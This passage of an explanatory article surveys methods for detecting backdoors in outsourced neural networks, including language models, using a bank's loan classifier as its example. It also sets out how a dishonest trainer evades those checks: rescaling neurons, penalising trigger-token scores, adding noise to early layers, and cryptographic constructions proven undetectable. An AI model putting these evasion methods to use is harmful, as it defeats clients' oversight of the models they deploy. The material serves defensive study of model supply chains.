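| Vision transformer, German road signs | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNet, TrojAI images | Pre-trained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| ResNet, TrojAI images | Pre-trained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformer, TrojAI images | Pre-trained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting made the method work on three of the four randomly initialised sets. It made results worse on the pre-trained networks, probably because their neurons mostly keep their positions during further training, so those positions carry useful information. The harm may be smaller than it appears in the table, since the method scored 0.99 both with and without sorting on TrojAI's hidden test set for the same round.

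In *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) avoid the ordering problem in another way. They pass inputs through the network, treat neurons that respond together as linked, and look for large loops of links. In backdoored networks they found loops with shortcuts between early and late layers, which makes sense if a trigger that the early layers recognise has to override the final answer. Unlike weight statistics, this method needs at least a few clean inputs.

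### The results

The table below gives AUCs on TrojAI's hidden models for the team that used weight statistics and for the linear method, and the best competing score that Huster and colleagues list. File sizes are averages calculated from each collection's total size. In the reinforcement-learning rounds, the models had learned by trial and error to steer an agent around a simulated world with lava.

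| Task | Average file size | Weight statistics | Linear method | Best competitor of the linear method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malware in PDF files | 0.2 MB | 0.99 | – | – |
| Reinforcement learning, first round | 0.3 MB | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Android malware | 8 MB | 0.99 | – | – |
| Malicious network traffic | 61 MB | 0.72 | – | – |
| Reinforcement learning, second round | 69 MB | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
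| Image recognition | 145 MB | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, 2022 | 149 MB | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, 2023 | 295 MB | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Question answering | 572 MB | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Both methods did very well on most tasks but poorly on the 2023 object-detection round, where the linear method was barely better than guessing. The winning detector in that round used a form of trigger inversion. The linear method's scores also depend partly on subtracting the weights of the public starting model, when there is one. Without that step, its AUC on question answering falls from 0.97 to 0.90.

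The figure of 0.72 for network traffic comes from only 48 test models. If half of them had backdoors, the standard error is about 0.07, so the detector's true AUC could be anywhere from about 0.57 to 0.87. In the same round, the detector's cross-entropy (lower is better) was 0.97. A detector that gave every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor would score 0.69. So although the detector ranked models better than chance, some of its confident predictions were badly wrong, and a client should not trust its stated probabilities.

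The choice of features matters as well. On the PDF round, the first team's statistics reached an AUC of 0.99, but another team's histograms of the weights and singular values reached only 0.67. The second team's AUC rose to 0.80 when its detector used the raw weights of the fully connected layers instead.

### From an AUC to a decision

An AUC describes pairs of models, but the bank has to accept or reject one. To translate, assume that the scores of honest and backdoored models both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and let d be the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation √2 times as large as that of a single score, so

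AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A false-alarm rate of 5% puts the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the honest average, which gives

detection rate = Φ(d − 1.645)

For an AUC of 0.75, d is 0.95, so the threshold lies 0.69 standard deviations above the average backdoored model. Only about a quarter of backdoored models exceed it.

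| AUC | Detection rate at 5% false alarms | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.52 | 6% | 1% |
| 0.72 | 21% | 7% |
| 0.75 | 24% | 8% |
| 0.87 | 48% | 23% |
| 0.93 | 67% | 41% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% |

With an AUC of 0.87, the check would miss more than half of the backdoored models at a 5% false-alarm rate. Even on question answering, where its AUC is 0.95, it would miss one in four.

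Real scores may not be normally distributed, in which case the same AUC can correspond to a very different detection rate. For example, a detector might score half of all backdoored models higher than any honest model but be unable to distinguish the other half from honest ones. Its AUC would also be 0.75, yet at 5% false alarms it would catch 52.5% of backdoored models, about twice the figure in the table. A client choosing between detectors should therefore ask for the detection rate at the false-alarm rate it can tolerate.

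### The labelled models the client doesn't have

All these detectors were trained on models labelled clean or backdoored. The bank has only one loan classifier. To build a detector the same way, it would need many more classifiers with the same architecture, trained on similar data with similar settings, and would have to plant backdoors in about half of them.

Huster and colleagues found that their method generally needs about 50 labelled models. One TrojAI round combined three language tasks with three architectures, which left only about 23 training models for each of the nine combinations, and many detectors performed poorly. After the organisers released more models and Huster's team added them to the training set, every detector reached an AUC of at least 0.6, but the average was only 0.77. Small networks can need fewer models; with sorted weights, 20 models trained on simple clothing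 images were enough for an AUC above 0.95.

If the bank could train 50 loan classifiers, it could have trained its own. It might use an existing detector instead, but it would still have to choose a threshold. If it scores n honestly trained models and sets the threshold at the highest score, the next honestly trained model has a 1 in n + 1 chance of exceeding it, because each of the n + 1 models is equally likely to score highest. A 5% false-alarm rate therefore requires 19 honestly trained models of the same kind, and a 1% rate requires 99.

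One TrojAI team had a test that can work on a single model. In the last layer of a classifier, each class has its own row of weights. If a trigger turns any input into one planted class, that class has to accept a much wider range of internal signals than the others, and its row tends to accumulate large positive weights. The team adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q test for a single outlier:

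Q = gap between the largest sum and the next largest / gap between the largest and the smallest

If nine of ten classes have sums between 1.0 and 1.4 and the tenth has 2.6, then Q = 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75. With ten values, chance alone rarely produces a Q above about 0.47, so the tenth class looks suspicious.

Like the widest-margin test, this test is no use for the bank's two-class model. It is also meant for triggers that work on every input, so it may miss one that works only on inputs from a single class. Reese and colleagues note that last-layer weights naturally vary more in some architectures and datasets than in others, so choosing a good threshold again requires a large collection of labelled models.

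Clients who buy further training of a well-known public model are better placed than the bank, because they can compare the changes in its weights with those that honest fine-tuning makes. In the rounds with little training data, one of the most successful methods trained several new networks to imitate the suspect one and used them as comparison models.

### Larger models and weaker backdoors

Reese and colleagues found that detection from weight statistics became less accurate as models grew, even with the dataset and type of trigger held fixed. One likely reason is that a trainer can make a smaller change to each weight in a larger model. To raise a neuron's total input by 1 when each incoming signal is 1, a trainer has to add 0.1 to each of ten weights, but only 0.0001 to each of 10,000. Ordinary differences between training runs could easily hide the smaller change.

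But a larger model also yields more features, so with the same number of labelled examples the classifier is more likely to pick up coincidences. The architectures differed as well, and backdoors may leave clearer traces in some than in others. The results only partly fit the general trend. Weight statistics had an AUC of 0.99 in all three rounds with files under 10 MB and a lower AUC in every round with larger files. But both methods detected backdoors well in the question-answering models, which had the largest files. These models started from pre-trained networks, which Reese and colleagues say makes weight analysis considerably easier.

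Task difficulty may also matter. In the round with nine combinations, question answering was the hardest task for the linear method, and the method did better on two simpler architectures than on the more complex RoBERTa. Huster and colleagues take this as support for the idea that spare capacity hides a backdoor. They suggest that clients order models no larger than the task requires, so that tampering is easier to see. The bank can easily do this, since it chooses the architecture.

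A trainer can also weaken the backdoor. A trigger that works less often needs fewer altered training examples and may leave a fainter trace in the weights. TrojAI tested weaker backdoors against detectors of every kind, so its mixed results don't isolate the effect on weight analysis. In the question-answering round, the scores of the detectors that did best on strong backdoors did not fall noticeably more than the others' on weaker ones.

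### Unfamiliar triggers and overfitted detectors

The bank doesn't know which trigger the company would choose, so a detector has to recognise backdoors unlike those it was trained on. Huster and colleagues tested this with 400 networks trained from scratch on clothing images, some with a checkerboard trigger and some with a faint watermark. They trained the detector on one trigger and tested it on the other. With sorted weights, the AUC was 0.97 and 0.99 for convolutional networks, and 0.83 and 1.00 for fully connected ones. Without sorting, the AUC was between 0.45 and 0.63.

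These results are encouraging, but only the trigger changed, while the architecture, dataset and training procedure stayed the same. In the 2023 object-detection round, the hidden models differed from the training models in more than their triggers, and the linear method's AUC fell to 0.52. A client who uses a detector built on someone else's models is probably closer to the second case.

Reese and colleagues looked for the same problem in three early image-classification rounds by running each round's detectors on the models from the other two. One team's detectors did well on the December 2020 round but poorly on the rounds before and after it. Another team's detectors worked better on other rounds' models with each new round, perhaps because the team had seen more kinds of model by then.

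Detectors also overfitted within a single round, learning peculiarities of the training models instead of general signs of a backdoor. In the February 2021 round, three submissions from one team scored very well on the training models and badly on the hidden ones. The team's next version did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and met the programme's target. Scores on the test set were not noticeably better than on the holdout set, so teams did not seem to be exploiting their repeated submissions.

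Across the programme, detectors worked fairly well despite changes in architecture and source dataset. They were extremely sensitive to other details, including the learning rate, the number of passes through the training data and the model's accuracy. The trainer controls all three. An unusual learning rate might therefore cause a false alarm about an honest trainer's model or let a dishonest trainer avoid detection without trying.

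### Cheap screening and deliberate evasion

The strongest argument for checking weight statistics is speed. In six of the seven rounds in which the first team used them, its detector took 9 to 50 minutes to process the whole collection. The 2023 object-detection round took 34 hours because the team extracted many more features and calculated singular values for many layers. If that time covers the 185 models in the test set, it comes to about 11 minutes per model, still far less than training one. The check needs no customer data, so the bank could let an outside specialist run it without sharing loan applications.

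Checking weight statistics can also catch trainers who have prepared for a different check. While designing the Android malware round, the test team tried an existing detector that used gradients, which measure how a model responds to small changes. The detector's AUC was 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one way of choosing the trigger. On the finished round, checking weight statistics still reached an AUC of 0.99.

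A trainer who knows the client will examine weight statistics can easily change them. In the tiny network above, the first neuron calculates 3 × r(2x). Doubling its incoming weight and halving its outgoing one gives 1.5 × r(4x), which has the same value as before for every x. A trainer can do this to any neuron in any layer that uses the function r, as long as they also double the neuron's constant term. The clean accuracy and the attack success rate stay exactly the same, while the variance, kurtosis, norms and singular values change.

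Sorting doesn't help against rescaling that differs from neuron to neuron. Neither does dividing each layer by its standard deviation, as the linear method does, because that only removes a change of scale shared by the whole layer. With a copy of the detector, a trainer could try thousands of rescalings and deliver the model with the lowest score. If rescaling were not enough, the trainer could train the backdoored model further with a penalty for high detector scores. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that weight-based methods can be evaded this way, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some types of network no efficient test of the weights can work.

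Trainers who download a standard poisoning script and deliver the result are much easier to catch, provided the client has a detector that suits the model. Even then, the detector gives only a probability, and the trainer could reasonably object that an unusual learning rate explains a high one. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis as a quick first screen, followed by trigger inversion, which can produce a working trigger for the client to show the trainer.

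## Comparing the model with a retrained reference

A detector that relies on weight statistics needs dozens of labelled models to learn what normal weights look like. A client could instead compare the delivered model with a single reference model and treat any large difference as suspicious. This works only if honestly trained models are similar enough for a backdoor to stand out.

### Where a reference comes from

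The client could train the ordered model again from scratch. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that retraining a language model with 1 billion parameters took about 745 hours of computing time on H200 graphics processors, or roughly four days on eight of them. The paper also cites a group whose models with 7 billion parameters took about 15,000 hours each on the older A100. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the smaller model would cost about $1,500 to train and each larger one about $30,000. Both sizes are small by current standards.

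Full retraining costs too much to use as an acceptance check. It also makes the delivered model unnecessary, since a client who retrains can deploy the retrained model instead.

Training a smaller network takes less compute. The compute needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data, so a model a tenth of the size needs about a tenth as much on the same data. But the smaller model will probably be less accurate, and the client can't compare its weights with the delivered model's one by one, because the layers have different sizes.

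Downloading a public model costs almost nothing, but it has to do the same task as the trainer's model. A client who ordered a classifier for common objects may find one, but the bank is unlikely to find a public model that takes its application form as input. The client also has to trust the public model's publisher. A public model is most useful as a reference when the trainer was hired to fine-tune that same model.

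### Comparing accuracy

With a single reference, run-to-run variation affects both accuracies being compared, because the reference may also come from a lucky or unlucky run. If the accuracy of honest runs has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or 0.71 points. Even with an unlimited test set, the client would have to tolerate a gap of about 1.2 points to keep false alarms at 5%. A smaller reference is even less useful, since the delivered model should beat it.

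### Comparing predictions

The client could instead compare the two models' answers one by one. Two models with the same accuracy may get different inputs wrong, and researchers call the share of inputs on which they disagree "churn". *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) trained each of its image classifiers ten times with the same recipe and measured churn between the runs.

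| Dataset | Accuracy | Disagreement, all images | Where the first model is right | Where the first model is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 5.7% | 2.6% | 53.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 26.8% | 11.4% | 68.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 15.2% | 5.9% | 44.8% |

The CIFAR-10 networks differed in accuracy by only about a tenth of a percentage point, yet two of them typically disagreed on more than one image in twenty. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also found substantial differences in confidence between runs, which suggests that the disagreements were not just near ties, where a tiny change in confidence changes the answer.

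Two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so churn can't exceed the sum of their error rates. For two loan classifiers that are each 94% accurate, the limit is 12%. If they disagreed as often as the CIFAR-10 networks, the bank would find about 570 disagreements in 10,000 applications, even with both models trained honestly.

A backdoor can change the churn against any reference by at most P(T), the same bound as for accuracy. For the 20-group checksum, P(T) is about 0.0001 percentage points. Churn between the honest CIFAR-10 networks had a standard deviation of 0.18 points, more than a thousand times as much.

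The client might try to reduce honest disagreement by controlling the randomness in training. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tried this with a smaller network on CIFAR-10. Two ordinary runs disagreed on 8.0% of images. Starting both from the same random weights lowered this to 5.7%. Also showing them the same images in the same order lowered it to zero on CPUs, but 3.7% remained on graphics processors because of randomness in the hardware. They also developed a training method that rewards two networks for agreeing. For the larger CIFAR-10 network in the table, it reduced disagreement only from 5.7% to 4.2%.

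The lack of variation between runs on CPUs suggests a strict check. The client could choose the random starting weights and the order of the data, have the trainer work on CPUs, then repeat the run and compare the two model files bit by bit. Any change to the data or the weights would show up. But the client would have to repeat all the training itself, on slow hardware.

A reference may be more useful to the bank after it starts using the delivered model. Suppose the bank runs both models on every application and sends the case to a loan officer whenever the delivered model approves and the reference refuses. Someone who has bought the trigger can fool only the delivered model, so the bank would send most of the 500 "profile-cleaning" customers to an officer, even though nobody there knows the trigger. If the models disagreed at the CIFAR-10 rate, they would differ on about 5,700 of 100,000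 ordinary applications a year, and perhaps half of those would go to an officer.

Even the simple scoring formula with 91% accuracy could serve as this reference. It would disagree with a model with 94% accuracy on between 3% and 15% of applications. However, comparing the two is a form of monitoring, and it gives the bank no reason to accept or reject the model on delivery.

### Comparing weights from separate runs

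A client with both sets of weights can calculate how far apart they are. If w lists all the weights of the delivered model and v those of the reference, the relative distance is

‖w − v‖ / ‖v‖

where the bars again stand for length. Chang and colleagues measured this for language models with 150 million parameters, trained on the same data from different random seeds. A seed is the number that determines the random choices in training, here the starting weights and the order of the data. After 1,250 training steps, the models were 1.41 apart.

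That is almost exactly √2, the distance between two unrelated vectors of equal length. The squared distance between any two vectors is

‖w − v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖² − 2 w · v

where w · v is the sum of the products of matching weights. If the two runs have nothing to do with each other, positive and negative products nearly cancel and this sum is close to zero. With both lengths equal to 1, the squared distance is then 1 + 1 = 2. The same thing happens with the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) on a plane, which are √2 apart because their directions are perpendicular. Identical models would be 0 apart, and exact opposites 2.

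Chang and colleagues also measured the distance between runs that started from the same seed.

| Models compared | Training steps | Relative distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 million parameters, different seeds | 1,250 | 1.41 |
| 150 million parameters, same seed | 1,250 | 1.12–1.15 |
| 1 billion parameters, different seeds | 69,369 (finished) | 1.42 |
| 1 billion parameters, same seed | 100 | 0.02 |
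| 1 billion parameters, same seed | 69,369 (finished) | 1.32–1.34 |

Even a client who knew the trainer's seed and copied the whole recipe would end up with very different weights. Runs with the same seed differed by about 0.0000025 after the first step. By step 2,500, they were about 85% as far apart as runs with different seeds.

Suppose a trainer plants a backdoor by changing the weights by 1% of their total length, in a direction unrelated to the reference. The squared distance rises from 2 to 2.0001, and the distance from 1.41421 to 1.41425. The same-seed distances in the last row of the table already differ from each other by 0.02.

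Some of the distance may come only from the order of the neurons, so the client could look for the reordering that brings the two networks closest together. But reordering can't remove differences in what the networks have learned, and the churn results show that honestly trained networks learn different things.

### When both models start from the same weights

Fine-tuning changes a model far less than training from scratch does. In the experiments in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, honest fine-tuning changed the weights it touched by only 0.06% to 0.11% of their length. A client who subtracts one fine-tuned model's weights from another's therefore removes nearly everything they have in common. A backdoor that adds a change of 0.1% would be about as large as the honest change, but it would be invisible between two models that are 141% apart.

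Chang and colleagues found one use for such a comparison while trying to reproduce the fine-tuning of OLMo 2 1B, a language model from the research institute Ai2. They fine-tuned two models from the same starting model with different seeds, and the unscaled distance between the two was 42.6. Ai2's published model was 4,955 away from theirs. Ai2 had started from a different version of the model than the one its documentation named. When Chang and colleagues started from that version, their result was 15.6 away from Ai2's.

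A client can use the same subtraction, which takes little computation, to check that the trainer started from the agreed model. Finding a backdoor takes more work, because fine-tuning changes the weights even when the trainer is honest.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* does this for trigger phrases in language models. For each token in the vocabulary, it measures how far fine-tuning changed the network's reaction to that token. Let D be the difference between the delivered weights and those of a trusted fine-tuned model in one part of the network, and let x be the signal that arrives there when the network reads the token. The token's raw score is

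‖D x‖

The client obtains x by running the original public model, so it never has to run the suspect one.

The raw scores say little by themselves, because some tokens score highly in almost any fine-tune. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes had token scores with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore also needs five clean fine-tunes of the same public model. It calculates the scores for all ten pairs of these and converts each token's raw score into

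z = (score in the suspect − average score in the clean pairs) / standard deviation in the clean pairs

For instance, if a token's score averages 2.0 in the clean pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and is 6.0 in the suspect, its z is 8. The method repeats this in several early layers and keeps each token's highest z. It then returns the token with the highest z overall as a candidate for part of the trigger. For the model that responded to "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger". It returned a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium models.

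The client can decide whether a model has a backdoor by comparing the model's highest z with a threshold. The study set the threshold at the largest z among clean models held out from the other steps, and reports that every backdoored model had a z above it.

| Model | Parameters | Backdoored models' scores, as multiples of the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM2-360M | 362 million | 2.2–12.3 |
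| GPT-2-medium | 355 million | 1.96–6.95 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 494 million | 1.34–4.52 |

The margins are smaller on the two models that were not the main ones used to develop the method. The threshold for Qwen also comes from a single clean model, so the next clean model has a 50% chance of scoring above it. The lack of false alarms on Qwen is therefore weak evidence.

False alarms did occur when the training recipe changed. Two honest SmolLM2 models, trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold. A lower learning rate changes the weights less, so subtracting the trusted fine-tune leaves mostly the trusted model's own changes with the sign reversed. The result doesn't look like the difference between two normally trained models. An honest trainer could easily choose such a rate, for example to protect the model's general knowledge.

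The study corrects for this by rescaling each model's changes before subtracting, so that their size in each part of the network matches the median of the clean fine-tunes. In a test covering 50 suspect models, the corrected method flagged none of the six clean models, compared with two without the correction, and still flagged every backdoored model. With only six clean models, however, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 39% and still give this result 5% of the time.

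A client would need six clean fine-tunes, five for the comparison and one to subtract. Chang and colleagues used about 30 H200-hours for each of their later 1-billion-parameter fine-tunes, so six would take about 180, roughly a quarter of the compute needed to train the model from scratch. If the client fine-tuned them for its own task, it could deploy one. But the method also worked with clean models fine-tuned for an unrelated task, so a company that regularly buys fine-tunes of the same public model could prepare one set and use it for every delivery.

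The client must also trust the public model. If someone planted a backdoor in it before fine-tuning, the delivered model and the clean fine-tunes may all inherit the same backdoor weights, and the subtraction cancels them out.

It isn't clear how well the method would work on the models that companies buy. All the backdoored models in the study had learned to answer questions about capital cities, and those in the main tests had at most half a billion parameters. The study cites another weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

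A trainer who knows the method can keep it from identifying the trigger. The study penalized the trigger tokens' raw scores in the training objective to keep them small. The trigger still worked every time, and clean accuracy stayed at 88%. The method no longer identified a trigger token for either backdoor tested, whatever the strength of the penalty. The trainer needs nothing from the client to do this, since the penalty uses only the public model and the trainer's own weights. The study reports no separate detection scores for these models, so a client can't assume the threshold would still catch them.

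In another attack, the trainer planted the backdoor only in later layers and added random noise to the first thirteen, about as large as the changes from an honest fine-tune. The method then failed to identify the trigger in any of the eight models, although the backdoor worked every time.

### Repeating parts of the training

A client can create a common starting point repeatedly during training if it arranges this beforehand. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) divides training into short stretches. One provider does the whole job and returns the weights after each stretch. For some stretches, the client also sends the starting weights to other providers and asks them to do the same work. Honest providers should return models that behave alike, because the models start from the same weights and have little time to diverge.

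The client looks for the group of models with the most consistent distances between them and checks whether the main provider's model belongs to it. Jia and colleagues recommend measuring distance by how the models classify partly masked images. When they compared weights directly, a dishonest provider could pass the check by using a lower learning rate.

They tested this with eight honest and eight malicious providers in each of 15 settings and classified 239 of the 240 correctly, or 99.6%. The abstract gives this figure as the share of malicious providers identified, but the detailed results show that the method caught all 120 of them and wrongly accused one honest provider. In another test, they trained backdoored models to imitate clean ones on the masked images, but these models could still be distinguished from clean ones.

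The method needs about six honest providers to work reliably, and the malicious providers must not cooperate with each other. If several of them returned models with the same backdoor, those models would also resemble each other, and the client could mistake them for the honest group.

Repeating the work also costs money. In one experiment, training consisted of 45 stretches, so having 15 additional providers repeat one stretch adds a third to the computing bill. Repeating nine stretches adds three times the original bill and gives only a 20% chance of catching a provider who tampers with a single stretch. However, a network may forget a backdoor it learned during only one stretch.

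All of this supervision happens during training. The bank receives one finished file from one company, so it has no intermediate weights to send to anyone else.

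## Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A trainer who knows which check the client will run can often prepare a model to pass it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, in some settings, a single backdoor can pass every check, including those nobody has invented yet. Their proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

### The game between trainer and tester

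Their definition involves three algorithms. Train is the honest training procedure, which takes labelled examples and returns a classifier h. Backdoor also takes labelled examples, but it returns a classifier h̃ and a secret called the key. Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns a slightly altered input x′ for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

Here 1 means "approve" and −1 means "refuse". In the bank's case, the key is the secret rule about the digits, and the "profile-cleaning" service runs Activate for paying customers.

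Undetectability is defined by a game. Someone flips a coin to decide whether to run Train or Backdoor, and gives the finished model to a tester, who doesn't have the key and must say which algorithm produced it. The tester's advantage is

|P(tester says "Backdoor" if Backdoor ran) − P(tester says "Backdoor" if Train ran)|

These probabilities are the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. A tester who flags 12% of backdoored models and 10% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.02. If a detector's advantage is at most 0.02 at every threshold, its AUC is below 0.52.

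A backdoor is undetectable if every tester with limited computing time has a negligible advantage. "Limited" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a size n, such as the length of the key in bits. Limited time means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n⁵. Negligible means that as n grows, the advantage eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and 1 over every other fixed power of n. Trying all 2ⁿ possible keys might expose the backdoor, but it takes too long when n is large.

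This limit allows far more work than an acceptance check involves. Within it, the tester can train reference models, plant backdoors in thousands of others with the trainer's own method, and build a detector from the results. The tester may know everything about that method except the key.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no black-box tester can detect it, and white-box undetectable if testers who have all the weights cannot detect it either. A much weaker definition requires only that the backdoor be undetectable to testers who see just averages over the client's data, such as accuracy.

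### Finding a difference means forging a signature

A digital signature is a string of bits that shows who approved a message. The signer creates a pair of keys, a secret signing key that turns a message into a signature and a public verification key that lets anyone check that a signature belongs to a message. A phone, for example, can use a stored verification key to check that an update comes from the manufacturer. Someone who takes the phone apart can read that key but can't use it to sign a fake update. In a secure scheme, a forger with limited computing time has a negligible chance of signing a new message, even after seeing signatures on many messages the forger chose.

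Secure signature schemes exist if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying large primes is a well-known candidate, because a computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, although most modern cryptography depends on them.

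In the black-box construction, the backdoored model treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature on it. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the trainer wants. Otherwise

h̃(x) = h(x)

where h is the honestly trained model. The trainer has the signing key, so Activate can sign any input by changing a limited number of its bits.

If a tester finds an input on which h̃ and h differ, that input must contain a valid signature. The tester never had the signing key, so the tester has forged the signature. Any fast method for finding such inputs would therefore also forge signatures quickly, which a secure signature scheme rules out.

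This also limits how well a tester who only submits inputs can do in the game. h̃ and h return identical outputs until an input contains a valid signature, so even a tester who chooses each input based on earlier outputs would submit the same next input to both models until then. The tester's advantage therefore can't exceed the probability of forging a signature in at least one of the inputs.

The earlier bound, P(T), applied to inputs drawn at random from the client's ordinary business. The signature argument also covers inputs that a tester chooses, such as noisy images, pasted patches and guessed phrases. It applies whether a model returns a score or only a class, so h̃ and h also have the same confidence and calibration on everything the tester tries. Their disagreement with a reference model is the same too. Combining these checks doesn't help, because the combination is just a longer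 series of queries.

Trigger inversion doesn't find the planted trigger either, even though it uses the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the full description of h̃ doesn't help anyone find an input on which h̃ and h differ. An optimised patch may still change the model's answer, but it would have the same effect on the honest model, so it isn't evidence against the trainer.

Signatures also protect the trainer's business better than a checksum does. Anyone who reads the checksum rule out of the network can use it to get a loan, whereas the verification key only lets them recognise signed applications, not produce new ones. A customer who has bought one altered application can't use it to work out how to alter the next, and neither can someone who has collected many old examples. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

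### What the black-box proof leaves open

The input needs enough room for a signature. Common schemes use signatures of 512 bits, while three freely adjustable digits of a loan amount hold only about ten, so one signature would fill 52 such amounts, though a name and address field could hold part of it. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has about 150,000 values, so the trainer could hide a signature by changing only the lowest bit of a few hundred of them. The theorem is therefore a more immediate concern for image classifiers than for models that read short forms. If the secret is very short, as in the 20-group checksum, a tester can find a trigger by trial and error.

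The proof also doesn't cover a tester who looks for the verification machinery in the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it, and say that someone with the model may be able to tell that it has a backdoor. They describe a version that needs only four layers and looks more like a naturally trained network, but they don't prove it would go undetected. The trainer would also have to fit the machinery into the architecture the client ordered.

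By the black-box theorem, customers who can only query a proprietary model cannot detect the backdoor with any feasible test. The bank has the weights, so for the bank the theorem rules out only checks based on the model's answers.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

The white-box results concern networks with one hidden layer of random weights. One way to build such a network is the method of random Fourier features. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by random weights g, adds a random constant b, and takes a cosine:

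unit(x) = cos(2π(g · x + b))

The weights g and constants b then stay fixed. Training only decides how much each unit counts towards the final answer.

The dishonest trainer runs this algorithm faithfully on the client's data but uses doctored random numbers. They look like ordinary draws from a normal distribution, except for a hidden regularity in one secret direction. Adding the secret vector to an input shifts every cosine by almost exactly half a turn. Since

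cos(θ + π) = −cos(θ)

every unit's output changes sign, and so does their weighted sum. A refusal becomes an approval, unless the application was extremely close to the borderline.

Honest and dishonest training differ only in the random numbers they use. If a tester could tell the finished networks apart, someone could train a network with a batch of numbers of unknown origin and use the tester to learn whether the numbers were doctored. Detecting the backdoor is therefore at least as hard as detecting the regularity in the numbers. This is true even if the tester sees all the weights, the training data and the random numbers themselves, and whatever the tester computes from them, including kurtosis, singular values or a new statistic.

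The proof assumes that detecting this regularity is hard. The problem, called continuous learning with errors, is to tell purely random points from points that lie close to layers spaced evenly along an unknown direction. Earlier work showed that a fast solution would give a fast quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems.

A lattice is a regular grid of points that someone can describe with a few vectors, since adding and subtracting whole multiples of them reaches every point. In two dimensions, the vectors (7, 10) and (9, 13) describe a grid that also contains a much shorter vector:

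13 × (7, 10) − 10 × (9, 13) = (1, 0)

Finding short vectors in a lattice is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows a fast method in hundreds of dimensions. The assumption is that at least one of two tasks is too hard for any efficient algorithm, even on a quantum computer: estimating the length of the shortest vector to within a certain factor, or finding a full set of fairly short vectors that point in independent directions. This is a worst-case assumption, so only some lattices have to be hard, but a tester who could detect the backdoor could solve even those. Cryptographers rely on the same kind of assumption for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

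Goldwasser and colleagues also sketch a proof for random ReLU networks, whose hidden units replace negative sums with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. The network averages the units' outputs and compares the average with a threshold. The doctored weights vary slightly more than they should in a secret direction that involves only a few of the inputs. Shifting an application's inputs in that direction makes the units respond more strongly, so the average passes the threshold. A rejected applicant can therefore use this backdoor to get approved, though it cannot turn an approval into a refusal.

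This proof relies on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis, which here means detecting extra variation in a few unknown inputs. That task is hard if the planted clique problem is hard. In an example of the planted clique problem, any two of 10,000 people are friends with probability one half, and the largest group of mutual friends usually has about 20 members. Someone may then have secretly added friendships to make a larger group all friends with each other. An exhaustive search could reveal this, but it would take far too long. The conjecture is that, as the number of people n grows, no efficient algorithm can reliably tell whether this has happened if the group is much smaller than √n, which is 100 here. Unlike the lattice assumption, this conjecture requires typical cases to be hard.

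Both white-box backdoors are easy to copy. For random Fourier features, Activate adds the key to the input, so anyone can find the key by subtracting an original application from its altered version. A bank that obtained both versions from one customer could demonstrate the backdoor by adding the key to any other application. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a natural training procedure can have a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and impossible to copy.

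### Deep networks trained in the usual way

Most networks that clients buy have many layers, and training adjusts all of them. A trainer could start from doctored random numbers and otherwise train as usual. If no efficient test could distinguish those numbers from honestly drawn ones, then by the same argument none could distinguish the resulting model from an honest one. But the trigger might stop working once training had changed the first layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether it can survive.

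The white-box proofs don't settle whether a trainer could put a working backdoor in the bank's deep classifier that the bank couldn't detect. Weight checks reached high AUCs in TrojAI, but those results don't contradict them, because the test team didn't use the constructions in the proofs to build its models.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that these proofs need honest weights to be drawn from a known random distribution, and the weights of an ordinarily trained network aren't. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to other networks through obfuscation, which rewrites a program to hide how it works. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, this approach is far from practical, and even the honest models must contain obfuscated code. A client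 who had ordered an ordinary network would presumably notice the obfuscated code.

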